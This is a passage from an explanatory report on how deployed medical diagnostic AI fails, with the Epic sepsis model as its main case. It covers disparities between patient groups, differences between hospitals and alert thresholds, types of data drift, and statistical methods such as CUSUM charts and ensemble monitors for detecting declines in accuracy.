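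Missed diagnoses rarely reach the FDA, because they usually leave no event to report. Babic and colleagues describe one that did. In January 2019, the company HeartFlow analysed a patient's heart scan and returned a negative result. The patient later developed severe chest pain, and a second scan showed that the first result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported the case, although it traced the mistake to a human analyst and not to its software. Doctors discovered the error because the patient soon became much worse and returned for another scan, whose result they compared with the first. A cancer that a tool misses may take years to cause symptoms, and by then the hospital may have replaced the software.

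A tool can also fail without making any one serious error. Babic and colleagues imagine emergency doctors who find their triage software unhelpful and start to ignore it. The doctors have no reason to call this a malfunction, so they don't report it, and other hospitals keep buying the product.

The duty to report applies only to medical devices. If someone with a serious illness stays at home because a general-purpose chatbot told them not to worry, the chatbot's maker does not have to tell the FDA, even if it finds out. The FDA's new contract with ECRI to track AI devices in use may find some unreported cases, but only for products that count as devices.

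### Worse performance for some patients

A hospital can check a tool's overall accuracy and still not notice that it works less well for one group of patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The tool detects 92% of the cases in the majority (828) and 72% of those in the minority (72). Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses 28% of ill patients in the minority and only 8% in the majority. Someone has to sort the results by group to see the difference, and Babic and colleagues note that MAUDE reports can't be used for this.

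In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case of such a disparity in the journal *Science*, having found it without any incident report. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care rather than making a diagnosis, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the disparity.

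The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so anyone who checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong. The flaw was the choice to predict costs. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered it because they could compare the scores with the health records of nearly 50,000 patients. The patients were unlikely to complain, since people don't usually know about a programme they haven't been offered.

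Buyers of diagnostic AI still get little information about differences between patient groups. In the 691 FDA summaries that *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined, makers reported no assessment of bias for 631 devices (91%). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the same 903 devices as Ren and colleagues. Of the 43 devices that makers had recalled, 13 had a published clinical study. One of those studies gave information by sex and two by age.

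This doesn't mean the other tools work worse for women or older people. Some makers may have run the comparison without publishing it, and others may have had too few patients to learn much from it. If a study includes 20 ill patients from a minority group and the tool detects 18 of them, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A maker could truthfully report that it found no significant difference between groups, even if the tool missed three times as many patients in one of them.

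## Why do tools fail in new hospitals or as time passes?

Developers train a diagnostic tool on data from particular patients, whose illnesses staff recorded in a particular way. Its accuracy can change when a hospital with different patients, equipment or habits installs it, or when any of these change over time in a hospital that already uses it. The Epic sepsis model is unusually well documented because researchers outside Epic have tested it in many hospitals.

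### What version 1 learned from doctors

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

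In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after the doctor had acted. Singh thinks Epic's definition isn't the one that matters to a hospital or a patient, though he doesn't think Epic miscalculated.

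In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much version 1 depended on doctors' own suspicions. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
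| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before that point and before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the model's data could usually have reflected their suspicions. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that the model relied on such data, including blood culture orders, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Early scores also use fewer test results, which may explain part of the drop. But if Wiens is right, version 1 would do worst in the hospitals that most need a warning, where doctors are slow to suspect sepsis.

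Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe an infection is), AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at their four health systems. At the Massachusetts hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, AUROC didn't fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The two studies therefore conflict on whether lactate orders still give version 2 a large advantage.

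A correct alert can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2 gave a median warning of 3.4 hours before that point in Massachusetts, and medians of 1.9 to 10.3 hours at the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study. At some hospitals, a typical correct alert may therefore arrive after a doctor would want to begin treatment. Clinicians may decide faster when reading a written case than on a busy ward, so the real delay is probably smaller.

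### Why the same software is more accurate in some hospitals

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results for version 1 of the Epic sepsis model from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65. Performance varied even among the nine sites that belonged to a single hospital network. AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and between 0.60 and 0.72 at the seven where 4% to 8% had it. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

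AUROC compares a random patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, so a higher rate of sepsis doesn't lower it directly. But in a hospital with many very sick patients, those without sepsis often have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests too, which makes them much harder to tell apart from patients with sepsis than someone with a sprained ankle would be.

Dutta and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be, since all their hospitals ran the same retrained model. AUROC was 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those admitted from it. The overall figure was 0.89, partly because more than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. A hospital could therefore report a higher AUROC for the same software just by including more people with minor complaints.

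The model's accuracy also depends on patients' age. When Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, its AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would get far more false alerts than these hospitals' overall results suggest.

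Differences like these probably explain much of the variation in Wong and colleagues' study. AUROC was highest at MetroHealth (0.92) and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta (0.90), where most sepsis began in the emergency department. It was lower at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85) and the University of Michigan (0.82), referral centres where most cases began later in the stay. The four health systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one cause, but Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group, where the AUROC of individual predictions was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

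Responding to Patel and colleagues' review, Epic said that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The point is fair, because version 2 beat version 1 at every threshold in all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared them. Version 1's AUROC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. However, accuracy still varied between hospitals after each had retrained the model. Version 1 also remained in use at more than 100 healthcare organisations in August 2025, compared with 95 for version 2.

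Some tools keep more of their accuracy in new hospitals. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a combined AUROC of 0.79 in Patel and colleagues' review, close to the 0.80 that Epic reported. Its end-of-life index had a combined AUROC of 0.76, well below the 0.89 that Epic reported. But two of the three studies of that index covered only cancer patients, and the third, of older adults in general, found 0.82. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from testing the index on patients whose risks are hard to tell apart.

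Hospitals also differ in how they produce their data. Pathology laboratories preserve, cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, which can make a model less accurate on another laboratory's slides. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, note that software can even out some differences in colour. It can't make up for too few examples of a disease in the training data, or for differences in how pathologists at different hospitals label the same tissue.

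### What happens if a hospital copies another's threshold?

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, version 2 needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. Of the 1,345 sepsis cases in Michigan's data, 40%, or about 540, never scored as high as 14 before sepsis began. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed these cases and also those whose highest score was between 14 and 36. Its sensitivity would have fallen below 60%, probably far below.

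If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more sepsis but also raise many more false alerts. Neither hospital would get an error message, because the software would be working as configured. Emory's nurses would at least notice the extra alerts, while Michigan's might welcome having fewer.

The thresholds differ partly because the hospitals have different patients and partly because each retrained the model, so a score of 30 doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. In Massachusetts, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted from the emergency department. A single threshold may therefore be a poor compromise even within one hospital group. A hospital can find a suitable one only by testing the model on its own patients.

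A well-chosen threshold doesn't help patients whom the model can't score reliably. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% at both hospitals to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital that takes longer to run blood counts will get less from the same software, although no model could give much warning of sepsis that is already present when the patient arrives.

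### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues report two results for the same patients, an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Both come from a version 2 model that the hospitals had not retrained and were running in silent mode.

The two methods count false alerts differently. Suppose a patient stays in hospital for five days without developing sepsis, and the score is above the threshold in ten of the hourly checks. The per-patient method counts one false alert, while the per-prediction method counts ten. Suppose another patient scores high on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday. The per-patient method uses only the scores from the eight hours before sepsis began, so it leaves out Monday's alert. The per-prediction method counts that alert as false because sepsis did not follow within eight hours.

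Length of stay widens the gap between the per-patient and per-prediction results. Half the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alert about them. The per-patient analysis counts each of them as a correct result if their scores stayed low. The per-prediction analysis compares patients at the same hour of their stay. After the first few hours, most of the healthier patients have gone home, so the model has to pick out sepsis among people who are nearly all ill.

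The per-patient method puts the model at a disadvantage in one way, because the model has more time to raise a false alert during a long stay without sepsis than to raise a correct one within the eight-hour window. But most stays without sepsis were short.

The gap was narrower in Massachusetts, where AUROC was 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction, also with an eight-hour window. Retraining may have helped, but the studies also covered different hospitals and may have combined the predictions differently.

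Evaluators must also choose how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. At Michigan, staff would have to respond to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, 35 to find one who did within 12 hours, and 8 to find one who did at any time during the stay. The four-hour figure is the most relevant if an alert is meant to summon a doctor immediately, while the whole-stay figure is a better guide if staff use alerts to put patients on a watch list.

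Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still be false. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation of the same rule, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The likely reason is that an early false alert can block a later correct one. Suppose an alert appears at 6 a.m. and the nurse finds nothing wrong. The patient starts to deteriorate at 10 a.m. and develops sepsis at 3 p.m. The system mutes further alerts until 2 p.m., so the next warning comes at most an hour before sepsis begins, when it could have come five hours before. Patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alerts, so this affects the people the model is meant to help. The simulation may overstate the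 harm, because a nurse who has checked a patient may then watch that patient more closely.

### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

In Dutta and colleagues' study, the overall AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. The gap was wider among patients admitted from the emergency department, with AUROCs of 0.84 under SEP-1, 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.69 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. If a hospital switched its audit of these patients from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event definition, the measured AUROC would fall by 0.15 with no change to the tool. The same switch would reduce the median warning time across all patients from 4.5 hours to 1.4.

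Researchers recently tested Epic's separate sepsis model for children on 166,943 emergency visits at eight sites in New York. It identified only 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, with a PPV of 3% (TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*). Epic objected that the researchers had judged the model against the Phoenix criteria, which define sepsis differently from the model. The company also pointed to a hospital system in Atlanta where children with sepsis got intravenous fluids significantly faster after the model came into use.

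The low PPV mainly reflects how rare sepsis was, at about one visit in 900. The low sensitivity is more serious, because the tool would miss most cases at a hospital that follows the Phoenix criteria, although a different definition of sepsis might raise it. Sensitivity was even lower for Black children (22%), children under five and patients at smaller hospitals, but these figures are rough because there were only 189 cases in total.

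### Inputs, outcomes and drift

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in how they relate to disease, that can alter a tool's performance. Statisticians describe it with two variables: X, the tool's inputs, such as a scan or a set of laboratory values, and Y, the outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease. The probability of seeing a given combination of the two is:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

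P(X) describes how common each set of inputs is among the patients. P(Y given X) is the chance of disease in patients with a particular set of inputs, and a risk model estimates this chance. A locked model keeps using the estimate it learned from past patients.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which of these quantities changes. It reports the consensus of an expert group that Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, brought together.

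| What changes | Name | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| P(X), the inputs | Covariate drift | New scanner software alters the images |
| P(Y), how common the outcome is | Target drift | An epidemic makes pneumonia more common |
| P(Y given X), the chance of the outcome for given inputs | Concept drift | A new diagnostic rule changes which patients count as ill |

The same quantities can also change when a tool moves to another hospital, except that they all change at once on the first day.

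The scanner example in the table is real. A software update to a mammography machine slightly altered its images, and the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled for further tests tripled. Nothing suggests that the women themselves had changed. A radiologist might not notice such a difference in the images, but it shifted the AI system's scores, while the system and its threshold stayed the same. Rotalinti and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs recalibrating for each version of the machine's software.

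An epidemic can also make a model's predicted risks much too low, even if the model still separates patients with the disease from those without it as well as before. Suppose a model is well calibrated when 2% of patients have pneumonia, and the rate then rises to 6%. If patients with pneumonia look the same as before, and so do patients without it, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. But the odds that a patient has pneumonia have risen from 2:98 to 6:94, a factor of about 3.1. A patient to whom the model assigns a 10% risk (odds of 1:9) now has odds of about 3.1:9, which is a risk of 26%. PPV also rises, so a larger share of alerts are correct.

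Concept drift occurs when the same inputs come to mean something different. Dutta and colleagues' comparison of sepsis definitions is an unusually clear example, because the inputs were identical and only the rule for who had sepsis varied. A similar change occurs when hospitals adopt a new edition of the international list of diagnosis codes, or when a guideline changes the blood sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes.

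New treatments and vaccines can have the same effect. Early models for diagnosing COVID-19 did not account for vaccination because no vaccine existed. Rotalinti and colleagues class the vaccine's arrival as covariate drift caused by a hidden variable. It also fits their definition of concept drift, because once many patients had been vaccinated, those with the same recorded inputs as before could have a different chance of being ill.

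The types of drift overlap. P(Y) is the average of P(Y given X) over all patients, so it can't change unless P(X) or P(Y given X) also changes. A fall in accuracy doesn't show which type of drift has occurred, and the remedies differ. When a disease becomes more common, it may be enough to recalibrate the model's probabilities. When doctors redefine the disease, the developer may have to retrain the model on new labels. Identifying the type of drift requires separate statistical tests of the inputs and the outcomes.

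A tool can also cause drift by changing what clinicians do. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which would make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, since clinicians were seeing version 2's alerts. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely. But the hospitals already used version 1, whose alerts may have had the same influence.

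### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether the same thing had happened elsewhere by comparing the number of version 1 alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

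| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients who triggered alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. But even if none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have come to only 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, presumably about COVID-19 patients and others who were sicker than usual.

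The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the figures don't show that the model had become worse at detecting sepsis. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But even correct alerts could have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but showed no consistent pattern at smaller ones.

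According to Patel and colleagues, Epic's deterioration index had an AUROC of 0.80 at Michigan both for COVID-19 patients and for others, although about 21% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated and only 4% of the others did. In a different study of 500 COVID-19 patients, its AUROC was only 0.63. A new disease can therefore leave a model's ranking of patients as accurate as before in one place and make it much less accurate in another.

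### How common is decline over time?

The best-known figure on how AI models decline over time comes from outside diagnostic AI. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Daniel Vela and colleagues tested four standard types of machine-learning model on datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% got worse. This is good evidence that decline is common when nobody updates a model. But the combinations were not a sample of medical tools, so the result doesn't mean that a hospital's image reader or sepsis model has a 91% chance of deteriorating. The percentage also doesn't show how large the declines were, and a small one might make no difference to patients.

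There is little evidence on whether the Epic model's accuracy declines over time. Dutta and colleagues calculated version 2's accuracy for each week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. However, five and a half months is a short time, and they kept the model and the definitions of sepsis fixed throughout. The other version 2 results described here cover two to eighteen months, but the researchers reported one overall result for each site instead of tracking accuracy over time. A proper estimate would require testing the same locked model in the same hospitals for several years, using one definition of sepsis.

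## How can errors and drift be detected statistically?

A tool that misses 10% of cancers on average may miss none in one month and three in the next by chance. Before a hospital switches a tool off or calls the maker, it needs to distinguish a real decline from chance variation. Comparing the tool's output with confirmed diagnoses measures errors directly, but the hospital has to wait for those diagnoses. Other methods don't need them and can detect a change within days, but the change may be harmless.

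### Control charts and the CUSUM

Factories have used control charts for about a century to notice when a machine starts making faulty parts. A chart plots a statistic over time, such as the share of cancers that a tool misses each month, with limits that mark its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends the same method for hospitals. A value outside the limits probably has a special cause, such as a new scanner, on top of the usual random variation. The chart doesn't identify that cause, so staff have to investigate.

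A chart of monthly totals is slow because nobody sees a result until the month ends. It also judges each month separately, so five slightly bad months in a row may never trigger an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every case and carries the evidence forward. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, use it to monitor surgeons, but the calculation works equally well for a diagnostic tool:

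S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

S_t is the score after case t, w_t is the weight of that case's result, and h is the alarm limit. The weight is the natural logarithm of the result's probability if the tool has got worse divided by its probability if it hasn't. Suppose a tool normally misses 10% of patients with a disease, and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 20%. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each miss adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A detected case is slightly less likely (80% instead of 90%), so each one subtracts about 0.12, because ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) ≈ −0.12.

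While the tool still misses 10% of confirmed cases, every 100 cases add an average of 6.9 to the score for misses and subtract 10.6 for detections, so the score keeps falling back to zero. If the miss rate rises to 20%, they add 13.9 and subtract 9.4, and the score climbs. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later bad run.

The hospital chooses h according to how many false alarms it can tolerate. With h at 3, six misses among 15 cases would be enough to trigger an alarm. By a standard approximation, the averages for this example are roughly:

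| Alarm limit h | Confirmed cases between false alarms | Confirmed cases needed to detect a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 50 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 75 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 100 |

Each step up cuts the false alarm rate to about a third and delays a true alarm by about 25 cases. Because the faulty tool misses an extra 10% of cases, that delay means two or three more missed patients. *KAISEN* (2026) also suggests, from a simulation, that a higher alarm limit can reduce false alarms with little loss of detection. In 48 runs with an artificial shift in the data, doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and detected shifts from 41 to 38.

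The simple chart treats all misses alike, so it could raise an alarm only because the hospital has started to receive harder cases. A risk-adjusted CUSUM accounts for each case's expected chance of a miss, p. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a miss adds ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)) to the score and a detection subtracts ln(1 + p). Missing a faint tumour that the tool had a 40% chance of missing raises the score by 0.36, while missing an obvious one (p = 2%) raises it by 0.67. Cordier and colleagues built such charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon. The adjustment can also hide a problem. If a new scanner produces blurry images and the hospital counts them as hard cases, the chart will treat the extra misses as expected.

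Whether a hospital's chart reveals drift also depends on which statistic it tracks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the real rates. A chart of AUROC, which measures ranking, would have shown almost none of this drift. A chart of calibration, which compares the sum of the predicted risks with the number of events, is better suited to detecting it.

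### Why rare diseases take so long

A CUSUM for missed diagnoses advances only when a patient turns out to have the disease. Suppose a hospital wants to check whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed cases it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 69

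If 3.3% of patients have the disease, which is typical of sepsis in the hospital studies described earlier, it takes about 2,100 patients to get 69 cases. At 0.6%, roughly the rate at which breast screening finds cancer, it takes 11,500. A service that screens 20,000 women a year would need seven months to screen that many, and then up to two more years for the missed cancers to cause symptoms.

Smaller declines are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250 confirmed cases, or 42,000 women at the same 0.6% rate. If the hospital also wants to check a minority that makes up a tenth of its patients, it has to wait ten times as long. The CUSUM has the same problem, since it needs 50 to 100 cases in the example above.

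A fall in specificity is much easier to detect, because people without the disease are plentiful. The same calculation requires 69 of them, and a busy screening service sees that many in a day. Hospitals will therefore tend to notice excess false alarms long before excess missed diagnoses, although missed diagnoses are usually more dangerous.

Hospitals can also overestimate a tool's sensitivity if doctors order the confirming test mainly for patients the tool has flagged. If only flagged women have biopsies, every confirmed cancer is one the tool found, so its measured sensitivity is 100% however many cancers it misses. Statisticians call this verification bias. To avoid it, a hospital has to follow up at least a random sample of unflagged patients or link its records to a cancer registry.

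Simulations usually leave these delays out. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) ran a CUSUM on the sensitivity of a mammography model while they gradually changed the mix of patients. They report that it detected declines quickly, but they measured speed in batches of stored mammograms that already had labels. Those labels were radiologists' ratings, and 85% of the positive mammograms were rated "suspicious", which often turns out not to be cancer. A hospital could get such ratings within days, but its chart would then track agreement with radiologists rather than missed cancers.

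### Watching the inputs and outputs

If confirmed diagnoses are scarce, a hospital can monitor the tool's inputs and outputs. Input monitoring compares recent scans or laboratory values with those from a period when the tool worked well, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. Software first reduces each scan to a list of numbers that describes its appearance.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulates a clinic that collects 100 abdominal CT images a day. In the second month, the share of images unlike those the model was built for rose from under 1% to between 3% and 5%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart raised an alarm two days after the rise. An ordinary control chart, with limits three standard deviations from the average, raised an alarm on day 34, but most of the following days fell within its limits.

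Output monitoring tracks the tool's scores or the number of patients it flags. This takes almost no effort, but it can barely detect a rise in missed diagnoses when the disease is rare. In the earlier example, 1% of 10,000 patients are ill and the tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity, so it raises 1,080 alerts. If specificity falls to 80%, the number rises to 2,070, an obvious change. If sensitivity falls to 80% instead, the tool misses twice as many ill patients, but the number of alerts drops only to 1,070.

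In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of monitoring on stored chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. They ran two commercial AI products and checked the results without ground truth. At one trust, the platform marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and most had real faults, such as a badly positioned patient.

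For the outputs, the team estimated how often each product should report each finding, given the patient's age and sex. For each finding, they then ran one CUSUM to detect a doubling of the odds and another to detect a halving. To set h, they simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing had changed and chose the limit that produced a false alarm in about 5% of them. Four charts raised an alarm, including one for too many reports of a mass in the middle of the chest. All four could be false alarms, because if the two products had 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and chance would produce about four alarms. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts. They also lost the input and output data from the other trust, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted it.

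The platform also recorded how often human readers accepted the AI's findings. The team's statistical model estimated that acceptance at one trust rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions. The readers may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. These explanations can't be distinguished without confirmed diagnoses.

As discussed earlier, pooling data across hospitals can help detect a flaw that affects all of them, but it makes a local problem harder to detect. If one hospital in ten starts flagging 20% of its patients instead of 10%, the overall rate rises only to 11%. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated changes in a model's outputs at four sites. Monitoring the pooled outputs detected 55% of the changes, while comparing each site with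 its own past outputs detected 86%. Comparing each site with a shared baseline detected 90% but raised many more false alarms, because the sites had differed from the start. The study was small, and two of the sites had only 11 and 14 patients in their baselines.

### Does a change in the data mean that patients are at risk?

A change in inputs doesn't always cause harm. If a hospital starts treating more young people, the tool's inputs will change, but the tool may be just as accurate for them, or more so. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tracked a combined drift score through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Accuracy became more variable when the score was high, but the model became better at recognising some conditions, including partly collapsed lungs. The paper calls the score a sensitive but not specific sign of changes in performance.

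Researchers in Ontario tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*). A later paper, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, cites this study as evidence that signals from images and outputs can change differently from overall accuracy. It argues that when the signals conflict, a hospital should work out what has changed before deciding what to do.

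Concept drift, such as a new definition of sepsis, can make a tool less accurate even when its inputs stay the same. Monitoring the inputs won't detect this.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to run two separate tests. The first checks whether the data have changed at all. The second checks whether performance has fallen by more than an amount that matters to patients, and it needs confirmed diagnoses. A hospital could run the first test continuously and collect diagnoses for the second when the data change. This makes good use of confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce, but it would miss a change in how the inputs relate to the diagnosis if the inputs themselves stayed the same. Hospitals therefore still need to check some confirmed cases routinely.

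Large hospitals also need to be careful when testing whether their patient data have changed, because with enough patients the test detects trivial differences. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, a four-month difference in average age between two periods with 30,000 patients each is statistically significant, though no doctor would expect it to affect a diagnosis.

### Using several models to check another

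Stanford University researchers have developed a monitor that assesses individual results instead of averages. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) runs all five on each scan and counts how many agree with the hospital's commercial product. Most other ways to estimate a model's confidence require its training data or internal calculations, which vendors rarely give hospitals. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) notes that the EMM needs only the product's answer, and recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring.

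The team tested the monitor with an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

When all five models agreed, the product was right 91% of the time, compared with 65% when at least one disagreed. Agreement is therefore informative, but the 138 unanimous errors are a serious weakness. The study's counts imply that the product missed 532 bleeds, and that all five models also missed 117 of these (22%). If each model had missed 20% of bleeds independently, all five would have missed a given bleed only about once in 3,000. Instead, they tend to fail on the same scans, mostly those with very small bleeds. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

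They then simulated hospitals with different rates of bleeding. For scans with low agreement, they assumed that a radiologist would look again and always reach the right answer. A false alarm is a second look at a scan that the product had read correctly.

| Scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: gain in accuracy / false alarms | Product reports no bleed: gain in accuracy / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
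| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the product's accuracy without the monitor. The 38% gain is so large partly because more than half of the product's positive results are wrong when bleeds are rare.

Fang and colleagues seem too pessimistic in concluding that, for negative results, the monitor is worth its false alarms only where bleeds are common. By their figures, if 50 of 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the product would miss about 20. The monitor would prompt a second look at about 17 scans the product had marked clear, and four of those would show a bleed. Many radiologists would gladly recheck 13 normal scans to find four missed bleeds. The larger limitation is that the monitor would not flag the other 16 missed bleeds. The real benefit would also be smaller than the simulated one, because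 radiologists read these scans anyway and would find some of the bleeds without a prompt.

The monitor needs separate models and labelled scans for each new task. For brain bleeds, the benefit of more data levelled off only after about 10,000 scans. The team suggests tracking the level of agreement over time to detect drift, but has not tested this.

### When successful treatment looks like a bad prediction

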